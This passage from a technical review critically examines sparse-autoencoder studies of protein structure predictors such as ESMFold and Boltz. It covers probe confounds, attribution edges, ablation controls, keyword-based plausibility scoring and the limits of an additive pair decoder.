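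Checks against coordinates are more convincing. Liu and colleagues grouped pair features by the structure named in their labels and trained a probe on each group. One task was to detect pairing between strands, and the other was to detect contacts between residues four positions apart in a helix. These are the AUROC scores at block 24:

| Features used | Strand pairing | Helix contact |
|---|---|---|
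| Labelled as strand or sheet | 0.938 | 0.839 |
| Labelled as helix | 0.737 | 0.989 |
| Labelled as general contact | 0.829 | 0.943 |
| Random group of the same size | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| Whole dictionary | 0.965 | 0.992 |

Each group of features scores highest on the relation it is named after, so the labels describe more than the few examples in the prompt. The strand features are less specific at block 47, where they score 0.932 on strand pairing and 0.900 on helix contacts.

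Chain separation may also account for much of the score on helix contacts. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs, of which 96 are four positions apart. If 40 of those 96 were helix contacts and the test compared them with all other pairs, a feature that detected only a separation of four would have an AUROC of about 0.99. Comparing helix contacts only with other pairs four positions apart would remove this advantage.

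Amino acid type similarly confounds the scores of residue features. The feature that best detected glycosylation sites, where a sugar chain attaches to the protein, had an AUROC of 0.950. Among residues of the same type, its AUROC was 0.563, so it had mostly detected asparagine. When Liu and colleagues instead selected features by their AUROC among residues of the same type, they found one that scored 0.782.

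They also applied their detectors to 300 human proteins without functional-site annotations. Of 1,121 cysteines flagged as disulfide-bonded, 594 had another cysteine close enough to bond with in the predicted structure. Only 82 of 154 predicted glycosylation sites had the short sequence motif that this kind of glycosylation requires. The detectors can help find sites worth checking, but many of their predictions are wrong.

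### Tracing influence between features

Labels describe when a feature is active, but not what produces it. To find out which earlier features drive a later one, Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients. For a feature $i$ at one block and a feature $j$ at a later block, the strength of the connection, or edge, is

$$E_{ij} = h_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial h_j^{\text{later}}(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i}\, d\alpha$$

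The calculation has four steps:

1. Encode the vectors at the earlier block to obtain the code $h$.
2. Multiply the whole code by a factor $\alpha$, decode it and put the result back into the network.
3. Run the network to the later block and measure how sensitive feature $j$ is to feature $i$.
4. Repeat for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, average the sensitivities and multiply by $h_i$.

Suppose a later feature equals $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ and both earlier features are 1, so the later one is also 1. It responds to changes in $h_1$ or $h_2$ only when $\alpha$ is above 0.5, so each receives an attribution of 0.5. The attributions add up to the later feature's activation, which makes the method useful for dividing up credit. However, removing either earlier feature would reduce the later one from 1 to 0, so an attribution of 0.5 doesn't mean that removing the feature would reduce the later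 one by 0.5.

About two thirds of the attribution to pair features comes from earlier pair features and a third from the single representation, where features for hydrophobic residue types and buried cores contribute most. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' two-stage account, in which residue chemistry enters the pair vectors before geometry develops. Only about 6% of the attribution to single features comes from pair features.

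Each edge between pair features spans 11 or 12 blocks, so it can reflect pair transitions and an indirect route through the single representation as well as triangle updates. A strand feature at block 12 can also activate a strand feature at block 24 just because its direction is still present in the pair vector, even if no operation in between has used it.

### Ablating the source of an edge

Liu and colleagues tested the edges by removing the earlier feature wherever it was active and measuring the change in the later one. Their stricter control was a different change of the same size, with the same alignment to the direction the later feature detects. Their weaker control matched only the size.

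| | Single features | Pair features |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 1,063 | 1,129 |
| Effect relative to the stricter control | 1.42 | 1.64 |
| Cases in which the effect exceeds that control | 62% | 88% |
| Effect relative to the weaker control | 56.6 | 31.7 |

These results show that the attributed features have a causal effect in the running network, but the gap between the two controls shows that most of their advantage over an arbitrary change comes from alignment. For single features, an aligned change that does not correspond to the attributed feature has about 70% of that feature's effect on average, and in 38% of cases its effect is at least as large. The pair edges do better against this aligned control.

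Removing a pair feature also changed the predicted distances at the affected pairs 1.81 times as much as the control did. However, Liu and colleagues report that removing any single feature leaves the folded structure consistent. Each prediction evidently depends on many features, so a single edge explains only a small part of it.

### Who judged the edges plausible

Liu and colleagues conclude that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the edges. They used a fixed set of keyword rules to compare the two labels of each edge, and no biochemist judged the edges individually. For example, the rules link leucine to labels that contain "pack", "core" or "long-range", so an edge from a leucine feature to a long-range contact feature counts as supported.

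The 73% counts every edge equally, although the routes differ enormously in importance. The table combines the group's figures, with the edge counts for the two routes between representations calculated from their rejection rates:

| Route | Share of all attribution | Edges judged | Judged plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single to single | 2.8% | 770 | 79% |
| Single to pair | 31.8% | about 170 | 75% |
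| Pair to single | about 0.2% | about 670 | 63% |
| Pair to pair | 65.2% | 152 | 79% |

More than 80% of the judged edges belong to the two routes that end in the single representation, but those routes carry only about 3% of the attribution. Weighting edges by attribution lowers the share judged plausible from 75% to 66% for single-to-pair edges and from 63% to 46% for pair-to-single edges.

The rules also need a base rate, which Liu and colleagues do not report. They sort pair features into four specific classes: long-range contact, sheet pairing, helix packing and local turns. The rules accept an edge between a residue feature labelled as contact and any of the four classes. They accept three classes for secondary structure, two each for burial and functional sites, and one for disulfide bonds. If all categories were equally common and edges connected them at random, 12 of the 20 combinations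 would pass, or 60%. The true base rate depends on how common each category is and on additional rules for individual amino acids. Shuffling the endpoints of the real edges and applying the same rules would measure this rate.

Even a result well above the base rate would be weak evidence of mechanism. Leucine is common in protein cores, where residues from distant parts of the chain meet, so leucine features and long-range contact features will often be active in the same places. Their labels would seem related even if the network predicted the contact from something else.

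A real mechanism can also fail the test. The turn at N6 and G7 in the hairpin brings W2 close to W11, so a network could reasonably use a turn to predict a contact between residues further apart in the sequence. The rules list no relation between turns and long-range contacts, so they reject these edges, and Liu and colleagues attribute the rejections to the limits of their rules. The keywords for lysine include "charg" and "surface" but not "strand" or "sheet", even though Lu and colleagues could form hairpins by steering charge. The ablations are therefore better evidence for the circuit than the plausibility score.

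### Forecasting the quality of a fold

The codes also predict how accurate ESMFold will be. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each residue's pLDDT, which is ESMFold's own confidence estimate, and its lDDT against a reference structure. They used 452 proteins in total and tested the probes on held-out ones.

| Block | R² for confidence | R² for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
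| 24 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 47 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

At block 24, a baseline that used only activation size reached 0.17 and 0.08. Features for buried cores, buried strands and long-range contacts indicated accurately predicted residues, while features for exposed, flexible or terminal regions indicated inaccurately predicted ones.

The confidence result is less surprising than the accuracy result, because ESMFold computes its confidence from representations that the trunk produces. For accuracy, the important comparison is with pLDDT, which users already have and which has a correlation of 0.72 with true accuracy in these data. If that were an ordinary linear correlation, pLDDT alone would give an R² of about 0.52, and the code at block 47 would improve on it modestly. Adding the code to a probe that already has pLDDT would test this directly. Burial would also be a useful baseline, since exposed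 loops and chain ends are usually harder to predict.

### Residue dictionaries for Boltz-1

Two model cards on Hugging Face, *Boltz-1 SAEs* and evolve-away's *Model Card for Boltz-1 SAEs*, describe dictionaries for Boltz-1's Pairformer. The dictionaries come from the preprint by Jedryszek and colleagues, which originally had a different title. The team trained three dictionaries with different random starting weights at each of 25 blocks, using only the single representation, on 21.9 million residues from 84,074 proteins.

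These codes are much less sparse than those of Liu and colleagues:

| Dictionary | Numbers per vector | Features | Active | Active features per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, Parsan and colleagues | 2,560 | 20,480 | 100 | 0.04 |
| ESMFold single, Liu and colleagues | 1,024 | 8,192 | 16 | 0.02 |
| ESMFold pair, Liu and colleagues | 128 | 4,096 | 16 | 0.13 |
| Boltz-1 single, Jedryszek and colleagues | 384 | 2,048 | 256 | 0.67 |

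The Boltz-1 code uses 256 active features to represent a vector of 384 numbers, so it hardly compresses the vector and can easily spread a property over many features. At the trunk's output, the best single feature identified strand residues with an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the original vectors. For helix, the scores were 0.73 and 0.85. A probe on all the features recovered about 97% of the original probe's score, so the dictionary had kept the information but spread it across features. Jedryszek and colleagues therefore recommend SAEs mainly for suggesting properties that nobody has labelled.

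Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a language model can judge such features. They showed it four sequence windows where a feature was active and one where it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Over 141 features from block 20, the language model was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 features that passed the test with the language model, 16 also passed with this rule.

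Some features had a more specific meaning. One detected the histidine in a motif typical of kinases, and it activated on that motif 114 times as often as expected among histidines. Jedryszek and Crook caution that such a match does not show whether Boltz-1 uses the feature. A control similar to their simple rule could be used for pair labels, by comparing the language model with a rule that uses only the distance and chain separation of the activating pairs.

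The features also depend on the starting weights. The best features for amino acid types recurred in all three dictionaries 56% of the time, but those for secondary structure recurred only 16% of the time. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook found that a small penalty on the weights makes features more repeatable, but the Boltz-1 dictionaries already include that penalty. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for two text-embedding models, where dictionaries of different sizes and training data share many features. Liu and colleagues report no comparison between starting weights for pair vectors, so a specific edge in their circuit might not reappear in a second set of dictionaries.

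Random dictionaries would be another useful baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that language-model dictionaries with partly frozen random weights come within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when a probe uses five features. Liu and colleagues compare their labelled groups with random groups of trained features, which doesn't test whether training the dictionary was necessary.

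### A shared dictionary for residues and pairs

Migliorini and colleagues avoid a separate dictionary for pairs. Their PairSAE gives each residue of Boltz-2 one code and uses it to reconstruct both representations. It first summarises the pair representation:

1. Flatten the pair representation into a table in which row $i$ contains every pair vector that starts at residue $i$.
2. Compute a singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns of variation across the rows, and keep each residue's values for the 64 strongest patterns.
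3. Do the same for the pair vectors that end at each residue.
4. Join the resulting 128 numbers to the residue's single vector $s_i$, which has 384.

An encoder turns these 512 numbers into a code $h_i$ over 16,384 features. It uses the rule from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which fixes the average number of active features over a batch and lets some residues have more than others. Two decoders then reconstruct the single and pair vectors:

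$$\hat s_i = D^{s} h_i + b^{s}, \qquad \hat z_{ij} = D^{\text{row}} h_i + D^{\text{col}} h_j + b^{z}$$

The summary loses information before it reaches the encoder. It records which residues have similar rows within one protein, but not which channels make them similar. The decomposition also leaves the sign of each pattern arbitrary, so the first of the 64 numbers may have opposite meanings in two proteins, even though the encoder applies the same weights to both.

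The pair decoder has a more basic limit. It adds a contribution from $i$ to a contribution from $j$, with no term that depends on the combination. For any four residues, this forces

$$\hat z_{ij} + \hat z_{kl} = \hat z_{il} + \hat z_{kj}$$

In the hairpin, W2 faces W11 and W4 faces W9, so the residues in each of these pairs are about 5.5 Å apart. The crossed pairs, W2 with W9 and W4 with W11, are about 8.7 Å apart. The distances that a linear probe reads from the reconstructed vectors must add up to the same total for the facing pairs as for the crossed pairs, but the true totals are 11.0 and 17.4 Å. The best additive fit to these four distances assigns 7.1 Å to every pair, so it doesn't distinguish facing pairs from crossed pairs.

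The same limit applies to whole structures. If $x_i$ is the position of residue $i$ relative to the protein's centre, the squared distance between two residues is

$$d_{ij}^2 = \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \lVert x_j\rVert^2 - 2\,x_i \cdot x_j$$

An additive decoder can reproduce the first two terms, which give each residue's distance from the centre. It can't in general reproduce the last term, which determines which residues are close to each other, whatever features of the individual residues $h_i$ and $h_j$ contain. Classical multidimensional scaling subtracts exactly the additive part before it rebuilds a structure. A decoder that also multiplied features of the two residues could represent the last term.

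Migliorini and colleagues do not report how well PairSAE reconstructs pair vectors, and their tests concern residues and whole complexes. Features from block 64 matched UniProt annotations, and 291 of the 16,384 predicted Boltz-2's own estimates of binding affinity on new complexes with an R² of 0.528. They ran Boltz-2 without alignments, which substantially changed its affinity estimates. A dictionary trained only on the single representation might do as well on these tests, and comparing the two would show whether the pair summary contributes anything.

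### What the triangle updates write

Other dictionaries cover components that come before or after the trunk, or networks that generate proteins. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* describes dictionaries for a newer protein language model, and *bish-bash-fold* (2026) covers the diffusion modules of AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2. *FoldSAE* (2025) covers the protein generator RFdiffusion, and *VFUSE* (2026) covers its successor RFdiffusion3 and the predictor RoseTTAFold3.

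None of these studies appears to have trained a dictionary on the output of a triangle update before the network adds it to the pair vectors. Liu and colleagues come closest, but their dictionaries describe the vectors at the end of a block, which mix the triangle updates' output with everything else the network has added.

Sparse codes would suit the multiplicative update well because it multiplies two pair vectors. Suppose a dictionary describes the normalised vectors that enter the update, so that $\hat z_{ik}$ is a sum of directions $d_p$ with weights $h_{ik}^{p}$. If the gates stay at the values recorded in one prediction, and constant offsets are left out, the sum over third residues becomes

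$$m_{ij} = \sum_k \sum_{p,q} h_{ik}^{p}\, h_{jk}^{q}\, \big(A_{ik} d_p \odot B_{jk} d_q\big)$$

Here $A_{ik}$ and $B_{jk}$ are the update's two projections, including their gates. With 16 active features per vector, each third residue contributes at most 256 products. For W2 and W11 with T10 as the third residue, one product might combine a feature for nearby strands on $z_{2,10}$ with a feature for neighbours in the chain on $z_{11,10}$. Researchers could rank these products by how much they add to a contact feature on $z_{2,11}$. If the largest products came from third residues on short detours, the update would be doing something like the soft minimum. If they mostly matched types of secondary structure, it would be completing familiar patterns without comparing distances.
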